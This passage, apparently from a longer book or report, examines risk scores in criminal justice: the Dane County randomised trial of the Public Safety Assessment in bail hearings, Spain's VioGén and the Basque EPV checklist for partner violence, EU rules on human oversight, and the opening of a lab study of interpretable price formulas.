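From the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, the official who decided on bail in Dane County, Wisconsin, received a risk score in a random half of hearings and no score in the rest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the first real-world randomised trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions. The studies of Virginia, Kentucky and Texas had to compare people on either side of a cut-off, or courts before and after a reform.

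### The Public Safety Assessment

The county used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which a foundation now called Arnold Ventures paid to develop. Its developers looked for the strongest predictors in cases from hundreds of American jurisdictions, according to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that the developers wanted a tool that would work anywhere in the country without interviewing the defendant.

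The PSA consists of three point scores, which predict missing court, any new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. They draw on nine facts about the defendant's age, charges and record, but not on race or sex. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), from a project that helps courts adopt the PSA, gives the points:

| Fact | Missed court | New crime | Violent crime |
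|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or under | | 2 | |
| Current charge is violent | | | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and defendant is 20 or under | | | 1 more |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 | | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | | 1 | |
| Earlier felony conviction | | 1 | |
| Earlier violent convictions | | One or two: 1; more: 2 | One or two: 1; more: 2 |
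| Court dates missed in the past two years | One: 2; more: 4 | One: 1; more: 2 | |
| Court dates missed before that | 1 | | |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | | 2 | |

Staff convert the first two totals to scores from 1 to 6. They use the violence total only to decide whether to add a flag, which requires at least 4 points.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for missed court | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 |
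| Points for new crime | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–13 |

Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He is awaiting trial on another charge and missed a court date last year. His only earlier conviction was for a misdemeanour. Neither the charges nor the conviction involved violence.

- **Missed court:** 1 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date make 4 points, a score of 4.
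- **New crime:** 2 for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date make 7 points, a score of 5.
- **Violent crime:** 1 for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction make 2 points, so there is no flag.

The PSA does not recommend a decision, so each court system draws up its own table of recommendations. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes Dane County's table, the Decision Making Framework (DMF). It automatically recommends cash bail if the defendant has the violence flag, is charged with one of several serious violent offences, or was extradited at the county's request. For everyone else, it recommends release without payment if both scores are below 5, and cash bail otherwise.

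The table therefore recommends cash bail for the shoplifter. If he were 23, he would lose the two points for age, his new-crime score would fall to 4, and the table would recommend release.

His score for the risk of missing court is the same at either age because it doesn't use age. During the trial, Wisconsin law allowed courts to set only as much bail as was needed to make the defendant return to court. A table that requires money because of the risk of new crime fits poorly with that law. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) has since advised courts to leave money out of their tables.

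The same document requires staff to show the judge all nine facts but forbids them from adding up the points by hand, because people make mistakes. The arithmetic is still easy enough for a judge or defence lawyer to check.

### Even and odd case numbers

In Dane County, a judicial officer called a commissioner handles first hearings. A commissioner sees 20 to 40 defendants in an afternoon, usually for three to seven minutes each, and can order cash bail or a signature bond. Defendants given a signature bond pay nothing at first but promise to pay a stated sum if they break its conditions. The county rarely tries to collect the money.

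Court staff calculated the PSA in every case. If the case number was even, they gave a printout to the commissioner, the prosecutor and the public defender. If it was odd, the software blocked printing. Clerks assigned the numbers in sequence, so nobody could choose a defendant's group. In both groups the commissioner also had the police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family or record.

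One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases. Greiner and colleagues interviewed him while the trial was running. He called the PSA "the best tool I have" and said he would be astonished if it had no effect. He looked mainly at the missed-court score and the facts behind it, then at whether another case was pending, which prosecutors did not always know. He paid less attention to the county's recommendation because he suspected that it came from a debate about community standards rather than from evidence.

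He also doubted the violence flag, partly because he was unsure which crimes counted as violent. He said the definition covered offences with words like "shove" in the statute but not firing a gun into a building. A judge who reviewed bail later in the process gave the flag little weight because he did not know how it was calculated, even though the points for it are public.

### Decisions moved, outcomes did not

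In the first year's 2,262 cases, the commissioner was more generous to low scorers and stricter with high scorers when he had the printout. These are the shares who received a signature bond:

| New-crime score | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 89% |
| 2 | 86% | 92% |
| 3 | 79% | 87% |
| 4 | 72% | 65% |
| 5 | 56% | 46% |
| 6 | 41% | 25% |

Defendants with the violence flag received a signature bond in 57% of cases without the printout and 43% with it. For those without the flag, the printout made almost no difference. So either the flag influenced the commissioner more than he realised, or he was reacting to the other high scores and the cash bail recommendation that came with the flag.

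The complete data show the same pattern. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that signature bonds for defendants with a new-crime score of 5 fell from 58% to 45% when the printout was available. Bail of $500 or less rose from 19% to 30%, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

None of this had a detectable effect on outcomes. Police arrested 28% of defendants in the group with the printout for a new crime, and 27% in the other group. The groups did not differ significantly in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or measures of racial fairness. With roughly 4,700 cases in the trial, the margin of error on the difference in new crime is about 2.5 percentage points either way. A small benefit is therefore still possible, but the results rule out the large one the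 county had hoped for.

### Weak prediction or weak bail

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which they call their best current guess. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. Among defendants who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, those with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores.

That comparison probably makes the PSA look worse than it is. High scorers were more likely to face cash bail and so spend part of the period in jail, where they had less chance to miss a hearing. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021) cites studies in New Jersey, New Mexico, North Carolina and Texas in which people with higher scores did worse after release. But even if the PSA predicts outcomes, it may have been of little use to an experienced commissioner like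 Hanson, adding little to what he already knew. Without the printout, he gave signature bonds to 85% of the lowest scorers and 41% of the highest, so he must have been tracking many of the same facts.

The other explanation is that cash bail barely changes how defendants behave. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the other 95% would behave the same under either.

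If that is right, the trial had little chance of detecting an effect. For every 100 defendants with a new-crime score of 5, the printout led the commissioner to demand cash from 13 more. If 5% of those 13 respond to bail, that prevents less than one crime, and signature bonds for more low scorers would cancel some of the gain. The 5% is an uncertain estimate, but even if it were doubled, the effect would be too small for the trial to detect.

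If the PSA predicts badly, a better score might help the county. But if bail does not affect behaviour, bail decisions cannot prevent much crime, whatever score judges use, and the obvious response is to demand money less often.

Neither explanation accounts for the unchanged number of days in jail, because bail can keep people in jail whether or not it would have changed their behaviour. A likelier reason is that the printout led the commissioner to change who had to pay, while about the same number of people had to pay overall. Imai and colleagues analysed the first year's data on people's first arrests, in which 74.8% of defendants received a signature bond without the printout and 74.4% with it.

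The printout may also have widened the gap between men and women in how often they received signature bonds, although the PSA does not use sex as an input. With the printout, the rate rose from 79% to 84% for women and fell from 74% to 72% for men. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance, and Imai and colleagues treat them only as suggestive.

### Counting errors that nobody can see

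The commissioner could have made better decisions even though the crime rate did not change, by demanding cash bail from fewer harmless people while preventing the same amount of crime. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) therefore used interim data on 1,891 first arrests to try to count his mistakes. They call a decision correct if he demands cash bail from someone who would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond, or gives a signature bond to someone who would not.

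His false negatives are on record, but selective labels hide his false positives, which here are needless demands for cash. Earlier bail studies filled that gap with a statistical model, whereas the trial makes it possible to measure the change in false positives without one. The counts that Imai and colleagues published from a slightly earlier version of the data show how:

| | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) |
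|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Let *S* be the percentage of defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows *S*, but case numbers decided who was in which group, so it should be the same in both, apart from chance. Everyone who makes up *S* either received a signature bond and committed no crime, or had to pay cash needlessly. The share who paid needlessly is therefore *S* − 52.4 without the printout and *S* − 53.1 with it. The change is

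(*S* − 53.1) − (*S* − 52.4) = −0.7

and *S* has dropped out. False positives fell by 0.7 percentage points and false negatives by 1.1, so the commissioner made mistakes in about 1.7% fewer of all cases. But a simple comparison of these counts has a margin of error of about seven points either way. In their own, more refined analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error. Nor did they find that the printout made him better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

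This argument assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the choice between cash and a signature bond. But the commissioner usually mentioned the PSA in open court. More importantly, unless the commissioner had specified a level of supervision, the office that supervised released defendants followed the printout's recommendation if there was one and otherwise used its own judgement. If supervision changes behaviour, *S* might differ between the groups. That could have hidden a real change in the commissioner's accuracy or produced a false one, though probably not a large one.

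A more fundamental problem is how the method defines a correct decision. If bail deters only 5% of people, most of those who would commit a crime on a signature bond would also commit one on cash bail, yet the method still counts imposing cash bail on them as a success. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what a person would do under both options, but say that finding this out requires stronger assumptions.

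### The rule on its own

The rule's performance is harder to establish because no group in the trial had its bail set by the rule alone. The outcome shows whether the rule was right when the commissioner released someone for whom it recommended cash bail, but not when he demanded cash and the rule recommended release.

Suppose the commissioner disagrees with the table in 30 of 100 cases. He gives signature bonds to 22 people whom the table would make pay, of whom 16 stay out of trouble and six commit crimes. He demands cash from the other eight, whom the table would release, and an unknown number of them are harmless. Following the table alone would make the 16 pay needlessly, but not the harmless people among the eight. It would therefore be clearly worse on needless bail, with between eight and 16 more false positives than the commissioner. It would avoid six of his false negatives but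 could add up to eight of its own, so it could have anywhere from six fewer false negatives than he does to two more.

The results on the real data were similar. When the commissioner decided without the printout, the decision differed from the table's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, and the table was usually harsher. Following the table alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant.

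Whether the commissioner alone or the table alone is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the commissioner was better if one needless demand for cash does at least 1.78 times as much harm as one new crime by a released person. Below that ratio, they could not tell which was better. Many people would think the new crime is worse, and for them the trial leaves the question open. The table was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

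This result is consistent with the simulated gains from the two-factor bail score. That score was fitted to local records, and its cut-off was more lenient than the judges'. Dane County combined a national score with a local table that recommended cash bail more often than the commissioner thought necessary. When about three-quarters of defendants do not commit a new crime, a stricter cut-off will nearly always mean more needless bail, even if the score ranks people well. The result counts against this particular table, but a more lenient one might have outperformed the commissioner.

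Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for types of case in which the commissioner should see the PSA or follow it. The best policy was to show it only when the violence flag was raised and both other scores were fairly high. This would reduce his error rate by only one percentage point compared with never showing it. The trial therefore found no sign of useful complementarity between the commissioner and the PSA.

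The researchers also tested Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. They gave it the facts that go into the PSA and asked it to answer "cash bail" or "release". It too chose cash bail needlessly far more often than the commissioner. Llama 3 is now an old model, and the researchers used only a single prompt, so the result is not a guide to current systems. A stronger model given the same facts could easily be less harsh, but it would still lack the police account and the lawyers' arguments.

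### One commissioner who saw half the scores

One commissioner heard nearly all the cases, so the trial is close to a study of one man. He liked the PSA and had a good grasp of the facts it uses. A novice might have gained more from it, as the weaker counsellors in Melton's study of college grades gained more from a formula.

Dane County was also an unusual place to look for improvement. Between 2012 and 2016, 72% of its defendants faced only signature bonds throughout their cases, whereas judges in Kentucky had been releasing about a third without money bail. The county was also introducing other reforms, such as text messages to remind people of their court dates. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial the same research group has since run in four Utah counties, where judges make the first decision from files without a live hearing. Results from Utah would be a good test of whether the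 Dane County result was specific to that county.

A second problem is that Hanson could partly infer the PSA score even when the printout was withheld. He said that as he became familiar with the PSA, he got better at guessing the score in odd-numbered cases, though he could not be sure because the staff searched more records than he did. Any such guessing would make the two groups more alike and the effect of the PSA look smaller than it was. This is a particular risk with a transparent rule, because an expert who uses it every day may learn it.

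Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that judges' response to a score may itself depend on the experiment. They suggest three ways this could happen:

- Judges like to be consistent, so one who sees a score in only half of cases may ignore it, but rely on it if it is always there.
- A judge who sees many high-risk ratings may stop acting on them.
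- A judge who learns that the score has been wrong may trust it less.

The first would mean that the trial underestimated the PSA's effect in a court that uses it in every case. The other two could make the effect of a full roll-out smaller. Raji and Liu simulated these possibilities with the Dane County data, so they show that the problem could matter, not that it did. A trial with more than one judge could check by giving some judges the score in a quarter of their cases and others in three-quarters.

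Dane County began printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The county made this change without waiting for the trial's results, and the final summary came four years later.

### Changing the rule without making it worse

A county can try to improve a disappointing rule, but records kept under a fixed rule provide little evidence about alternatives. Everyone with 4 or more violence points gets the flag, so nobody has seen what happens when people with 5 points do not. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael and colleagues propose a cautious method for revising the rule despite this gap, while keeping it short enough to add up by hand.

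The researchers consider only rules of the same form as the current one, with whole-number points and a threshold. For each total of violence points, they compare cases with and without the printout to see how much the PSA changed the rate of new violent arrests. They then assume that the effect changes only gradually from one total to the next. This gives a range of plausible results for flagging people the current rule does not flag, or for not flagging people it does.

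A policymaker also has to decide how many needless flags are worth accepting to prevent one violent crime. If this number is *u*, the value of a rule is

value = −(share flagged) − *u* × (share arrested for violence)

With *u* = 7, removing the flag from 100 people is worthwhile if it leads to no more than 14 extra violent arrests. The method compares each alternative with the current rule under the least favourable assumptions in the plausible range. It picks the alternative that does best in this comparison, and keeps the current rule if none would be an improvement.

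For any *u* up to 7, the method raised the threshold for the flag from 4 points to at least 6, even under the most cautious assumptions the researchers tried. At a threshold of 6, about 95% of the people now flagged would lose the flag. The method raised the threshold because the printout increased the use of cash bail by over 30 percentage points for people with more than 4 points, yet those with 5 points were not arrested for violence any less often. When the researchers kept the threshold at 4 and let the points vary, the method gave less weight to violent charges and convictions. In both versions, the method kept the existing rule once *u* was high enough, at around 13 or 14 under typical settings.

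Only 109 of the 1,891 defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so the conclusion rests on very few events. The researchers also used a confidence level of 80% instead of the usual 95%, and nobody can use the data to verify the assumption of gradual change. The revised rule is "safe" only if that assumption holds and the policymaker's *u* is the right one. These calculations also counted the flag itself as a harm, rather than the bail that followed. When the researchers assigned the harm to the commissioner's decision instead, the results were too uncertain to support any change.

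The data did not support changing the other two scores or the county's table either. Those scores have six levels each, which leaves few cases near any one boundary. Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that a lack of evidence for a change does not show that the current rule is good. Their method favours the existing rule by design, even if that rule is bad.

Dane County could not adopt the new flag, because Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research does not let courts that use the PSA change its points or thresholds. But the county could change its own table so that the flag no longer leads automatically to cash bail. For example, a 30-year-old charged with a minor assault might have a non-violent charge pending and one earlier conviction, for a non-violent misdemeanour. The assault gives him 2 violence points and the other two facts 1 each, so he is flagged and the table recommends cash bail.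 His other two scores are both 3, and without the automatic rule the table would recommend a signature bond.

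## Police scores for domestic violence in Spain

Spanish police officers rarely seem to override their risk scores, unlike the American judges, who often do. When a woman reports violence by a current or former partner, software called VioGén turns an officer's answers to a questionnaire into a risk level, which determines how much police protection she gets. According to the most widely quoted figure, officers keep that level in 95% of cases. The Basque police instead use the EPV, a 20-item checklist for predicting serious violence against a partner. Anyone can look up the checklist and add up the score on paper.

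Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007, and police use it everywhere except the Basque Country and Catalonia. RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026) reports nearly nine million assessments since then. Active cases rose from 55,000 in 2018 to 107,000 in September 2026.

### How VioGén sets a level

In *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms from the outside, describes the version then in use. An officer marks 35 possible warning signs as present or absent, and the software adds up the weights of those present. In an earlier version, a sum of up to 9.4 meant negligible risk, up to 21.9 low, up to 34.7 medium, up to 45.3 high, and anything above that extreme.

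VioGén therefore works like a point score, but it has too many items and decimals to apply by hand, and the ministry has not let outsiders check the current formula. Its developers estimated that weighting the items raised the AUC by only about 0.02, apparently compared with counting them. If that was the comparison, a published count would rank women by risk almost as well.

The developers set the thresholds so that few dangerous cases would fall into the lowest level, but they also matched the number of women at each level to the resources available to protect them, so a woman's level depends partly on police staffing. Women at the extreme level get round-the-clock protection. Under the rules in force until 2025, police reassessed extreme cases within 72 hours, high ones within a week, medium ones within 30 days and low ones within 60.

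Since 2019 the software has calculated a separate score for the risk of homicide. If this score is high, judges and prosecutors receive an automatic alert.

### A checklist that anyone can add up

Echeburúa, Amor and colleagues (2010), in *Escala de Predicción del Riesgo de Violencia Grave contra la pareja*, published the revised EPV with all its points:

| Points each | Items |
|---|---|
| 3 | Violence getting worse in the past month; serious threats or death threats in the past month; threats with weapons or dangerous objects; clear intention to injure seriously; intense jealousy or control; violence towards other people; alcohol or drug abuse; cruelty without remorse; excuses for the violence; victim's fear of being killed in the past month; victim's attempts to withdraw complaints or go back on leaving him |
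| 2 | Recent harassment or breach of a restraining order; violence that could cause injury; violence in front of children or relatives; sexual assault; violence towards an earlier partner; victim ill, alone or dependent |
| 1 | Either person of foreign origin; recent separation; mental illness with abandoned treatment |

A total of 0–9 means low risk, 10–23 moderate and 24–48 high.

Suppose a woman left her husband two months ago (1 point). He sends her constant messages (2) and is intensely jealous (3), and she has nobody to turn to (2). The total is 8, a low risk. If the officer learns that he beat an earlier partner, the total rises to 10, a moderate risk. Five three-point items, such as death threats, threats with a knife, heavy drinking, cruelty and her fear of being killed, would bring it to 25, a high risk. If the officer forgot to ask about drinking, the total would be 22 and the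 risk only moderate.

Echeburúa and colleagues set each item's points by how closely it correlated with the other items in 450 completed forms, not by how well it predicted later violence. This method is questionable because an item that adds new information may correlate only weakly with the rest. Recent separation got only one point for this reason, whereas VioGén's developers counted a woman's stated wish to end the relationship among 13 critical signs of homicide risk. Foreign origin did not correlate with the other items but kept its point because Echeburúa's team wanted to preserve the original set of 20.

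### Who can see the reasoning

| | VioGén | EPV |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | The questions and the resulting level | The questions, points and total |
| Judge | The level, and an alert if the homicide score is high | The result, without the answers behind it |
| Woman who reported | Her level and the main signs behind it, under the current rules | No explanation of the result in court |
| Outsiders | The questions and some older thresholds | The questions, points and cut-offs |

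The EPV's points are in a published article, so a researcher can see almost exactly how it produces a score, but a judge can see very little of this. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2024) quotes a Basque judge who tried repeatedly to find out what a score was based on and failed. A defence lawyer could still tell the court that the police considered the risk low. Some judges have only an hour to decide on protective measures, so the article is little help to them.

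One woman's case shows why the answers on the form matter. Her ex-husband was stalking her and her daughter, walking around their house and ringing the entryphone, but had not threatened to kill her. The judge thought the risk was high, although the EPV result was low. Valdivia and colleagues say that the tool did not cover the stalking. It has an item for harassment, but the user guide's examples are threatening calls, repeated messages and pressure on the children, so an officer might not tick it. Ticking it would add only two points in the revised version. A judge who could see the form would notice this.

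Judges elsewhere in Spain may also look beyond the score. In *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, the BBC interviews a judge in Malaga who treats the VioGén level as one piece of evidence. She sometimes grants restraining orders to women rated at negligible or low risk, and sometimes finds no danger when the level is medium or high. But no systematic study has measured how much VioGén influences judges in general.

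### Where the 95% figure comes from

Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, credits the 95% figure to the Eticas audit, but Eticas took it from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. The Eticas report misstates it at one point as 95% of officers, though elsewhere it correctly refers to 95% of cases. The figure is twelve years old and predates both the 2019 questionnaire and the 2025 reform. Officers may still accept nearly every level, but the figure doesn't measure how they use VioGén today.

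Officers may raise the risk level but not lower it, so the records overstate how often they agree with it. Suppose an officer thinks 5 levels in 100 are too low and 10 are too high. The officer raises the 5 but must leave the 10, so the records show 95% acceptance despite 15 disagreements. An officer can also get a different level by changing an answer on the form, which would not count as an override.

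The one-way rule makes sense if missing a dangerous man is much worse than protecting a woman who turns out to be safe. But raising the risk level gives the police more work, because they then have to contact the woman more often. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic level when the pandemic increased their workload. This could be automation bias, or officers may have had no time to deal with more high-risk cases.

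To tell whether 95% is too high, the ministry would need the count of exceptions that Meehl asked for. It would have to compare later violence against women whose risk level officers raised with later violence against similar women whose level officers did not change.

### What the deaths show

Critics often point to women whose partners killed them after VioGén had put them at a low level. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues give both the number of deaths and the death rate at each level:

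| Level | Women killed after an earlier report, 2007–2016 | Share of cases ending in a killing, 2013–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 40 | 0.01% |
| Low | 24 | 0.02% |
| Medium | 13 | 0.05% |
| High | 4 | 0.32% |
| Extreme | 0 | not reported |

Most of the women who were killed had been at the two lowest levels, yet the death rate was 32 times higher at the high level than at the negligible one. This is possible because so few women are at the high level. If 99,000 women were at the low level and 1,000 at the high level, then at the rates in the table about 20 women in the first group would die and three in the second. The level therefore does help predict danger, but most deaths will still occur among women who get little protection.

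The selective labels problem arises here too, so the rates may understate how well VioGén identifies dangerous men. Women at the high level get more protection, which presumably prevents some killings.

Infobae's *La mitad de las víctimas de violencia de género en Madrid* (2026) reports that partners or former partners killed eight women in the Madrid region in 2025. Four of the women were in VioGén, all at the low risk level, and a regional minister concluded that the system's algorithms "do not work". El Español's *Alicante tiene 7.100 mujeres en el nuevo VioGén 2.0* (2026) gives a full breakdown for Alicante, where 80% of active cases are at the low level. If the share in Madrid is similar, four women chosen at random from its active cases would all be at that level about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The four deaths therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the algorithm works.

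National totals also require caution. Sanz Gallardo reports that 247 women were killed after a police assessment, 55 of whom had been rated at negligible or low risk. These figures come from The New York Times via another organisation. They are hard to reconcile with Martínez Garay and colleagues' table, which counts 64 women killed after a negligible or low rating by 2016. The 55 probably come from a review of only some of the deaths.

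Many other women were never assessed. AIthropology Lab's *Who bears the burden of proof* (2026) counts 47 killings up to 23 November 2026 and finds no earlier report in 34 of them. Eight of the other 13 women had a restraining order in force, which the killer broke. A court had already recognised the danger to these eight women, so a more accurate score might not have saved them.

The main VioGén level estimates the risk of any new violence, including psychological abuse and breaches of court orders, and was not designed to predict killings. For the separate homicide score, *La valoración policial del riesgo del homicidio de pareja en España* reports an AUC of 0.80, a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 60%. About 19% of the cases it flagged were homicides. However, judging by these figures, killings made up about a tenth of the study's sample, far more than among ordinary police reports.

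Martínez Garay and colleagues calculate that the score would identify at most 13 of the roughly 16 women killed each year after making a report. It flagged about 11,000 cases in an average month of 2024, so if courts jailed every flagged man, they would jail about 846 for each killing prevented. The researchers conclude that a flag can justify closer police protection but not detention before trial.

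### The severe cases that the EPV missed

Valdivia and colleagues re-examined published results for the original EPV, which gave one point for each item and counted 10 or more as high risk. Its developers had used data on 1,081 men whom women reported to the Basque police in 2005 and 2006. Police had classed 269 of these men as severely violent. The checklist rated only 129 of them as high risk and missed the other 140, or 52%. It also rated 151 of the 812 less violent men as high risk. Overall, it classified 73.1% of the men correctly, slightly fewer than the 75.1% that would have been correct if every man had been classed as less violent. Its AUC was 0.69.

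Valdivia and colleagues sometimes describe the missed cases as rated "low risk", which overstates the error. The original EPV had a moderate band from 5 to 9 points, and many of the 140 men may have been in it. "Severe" meant violence that had already happened, such as attempted murder, use of a weapon or injury, so the misses were not failed forecasts. If anything, this makes the result worse, because the two groups should have been easy to separate. Some of the items cover weapons and injuries, and the developers had picked the 20 items from 58 using the same men.

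A cut-off of 8 would have classified 65% of men in each group correctly. The developers preferred 10 because a lower cut-off would label too many less violent men as dangerous. Valdivia and colleagues reply that missing a severe case is worse. They seem right if the result only determines police protection, but a court that uses it to restrict a man's movements has more reason to worry about false positives.

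Nobody knows whether the revised points are better. *Evaluación de la escala EVP-R*, a review by the Spanish psychologists' association (COP), notes that the 48% sensitivity belongs to the original version and that the revised articles give no equivalent figure. No one has carried out a true test of prediction either. Such a test is difficult because police protect the women during any follow-up.

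The quality of the answers is another concern. Echeburúa and colleagues collected forms from 2008 but had to exclude 1,412 incomplete ones, leaving only 450. The revised EPV fills most gaps with an average of the answers given, but judges cannot see whether this has happened. Some items are also matters of opinion. Officers recorded "very intense" jealousy in 77% of severe cases and 56% of the others, but they may differ on what counts as "very intense". When two officers independently assessed 72 cases, their totals correlated at 0.73, so they often but not always agreed.

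### Whether officers would do worse without a score

Eticas found similar problems with VioGén's questionnaire when it interviewed 31 women. More than 80% described some difficulty. Several had answered while in shock, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. About 35% did not know their risk level because nobody had told them. Eticas recruited the women through a survivors' network, so they may not be typical. It also goes too far in concluding that 80% of cases had poor or biased inputs, because a woman can find a question confusing and still answer it correctly.

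VioGén may systematically underestimate the danger to foreign-born women. Martínez Garay and colleagues found that these women are over-represented at its lowest risk levels. The ministry says this is because they report fewer new attacks after their first complaint. But relative to population, about five times as many foreign-born women as Spanish-born women were killed after making a report. Foreign-born women may suffer just as many new attacks but return to the police less often. If so, a formula fitted to police records would miss the attacks they don't report.

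The ministry's head of research on gender violence, Juan José López-Ossorio, told the BBC that further violence becomes much less likely once a woman has police protection. Martínez Garay and colleagues also cite a study suggesting that VioGén reduces repeat violence. This is good evidence for protecting women but weaker evidence for the score, because protection might work equally well if officers decided who needed it.

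Defenders can also argue that the scores improved on earlier practice. COP says that in the Basque Country the officer who took the complaint used to judge the danger subjectively, and calls the EPV a clear improvement. One woman's experience in the Eticas interviews supports this view. Officers in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her own country. Officers in another city accepted it, and VioGén rated her risk as high. A standard questionnaire makes it harder for a hostile officer to dismiss a woman, if the officer fills it in.

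López-Ossorio also dismisses the Eticas audit because it did not use VioGén's own data. But the ministry had not taken up Eticas's offer of a free, confidential audit from the inside, and it has seldom given academics access. López-Ossorio fears that an outside audit could endanger the women or compromise police procedures. The ministry could reduce these risks by letting auditors work with anonymised records on its own premises.

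### What VioGén 2 changed

The ministry introduced a new technical platform, VioGén 2, in October 2024, according to Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). A new police protocol followed in mid-2025. It abolished the negligible level, which had covered 45% of active cases in 2021, and kept the low, medium, high and extreme levels.

Removing the negligible level may protect some women better, because the name could suggest that a woman had nothing to fear. The Ministerio de Igualdad explains that women at that level received the same basic police measures as anyone else who reported a crime, a review every three months and further protection if they needed it. Under the new protocol, police review women at the low level every 90 days if no court measures are in force, so for some women the time between reviews has not changed.

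Officers must now tell each woman her risk level and the main signs behind it, which lets her correct mistakes. Sanz Gallardo adds that they must also record more about the circumstances of each case, and sees this as an attempt to restore human judgement. Officers can still raise the level but not lower it, and nobody has published figures on whether they now raise it more often.

In December 2026 the ministry told RTVE that it was developing a new predictive model, whose inputs will include attempted strangulation, assaults during pregnancy, control of money, digital harassment and cruelty to pets.

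### European rules on human oversight

EU law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. Valdivia and colleagues cite the rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but most police work falls under a separate directive. It forbids solely automated decisions that seriously affect a person, unless national law allows them with safeguards such as the right to human intervention. *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), which created the new protocol, therefore applies the Spanish law that implements the directive. A decision still counts as automated if a person merely approves the computer's answer, and European regulators have warned organisations against "fabricating" human involvement.

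In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the GDPR rule to SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else, such as a bank, relies heavily on it. The ruling does not directly cover the police, but the same reasoning could apply to VioGén, because each risk level leads to a set of protection measures. The ministry could reply that officers gather the facts and can raise the score. Good evidence on how often officers raise the score would therefore matter in court as well as in research.

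The EU's AI Act sets more detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, and Sanz Gallardo places VioGén in that category. The Act does list police systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. But Martínez Garay and colleagues note that until 2024 VioGén's algorithms used classical statistics instead of AI, so it is debatable whether the Act covers them. The Act almost certainly does not cover a paper checklist like the EPV, regardless of how many severe cases it misses.

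The Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system understand its limits, watch for automation bias and be able to disregard or reverse its output. VioGén gives officers only part of that power to override, because they can raise the risk level it assigns but not lower it.

These duties probably do not bind VioGén yet. Since February 2025 the Act has banned predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality, but VioGén also uses reported acts of violence. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Under the Act's transitional rules, public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems they already use comply, unless the design changes significantly. The ministry's new predictive model could be such a change, and the duties would then apply sooner.

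## Experiments on whether seeing the logic improves decisions

Rules on human oversight, such as those in the EU's AI Act, assume that people who understand how a system works will notice when it goes wrong. Researchers can rarely test this in courts or police forces, because each uses one system in one form. In a laboratory, they can give everyone the same predictions but show only some people how the system works.

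### A formula for apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did this in four experiments with 3,800 lay people recruited online. Participants estimated what apartments in one part of Manhattan had sold for. They saw eight facts about each apartment and a price predicted by a formula. For some participants, the formula used only two of the facts:

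price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For other participants, the formula used all eight features. Half the participants in each group saw the weights, which were hidden from the other half. The two formulas were about equally accurate and agreed on nearly every apartment in the test, so only the presentation differed.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom got no formula. Participants practised on 10 apartments, learning their true prices, and then worked through 12 new ones. For each new apartment, those with a formula guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

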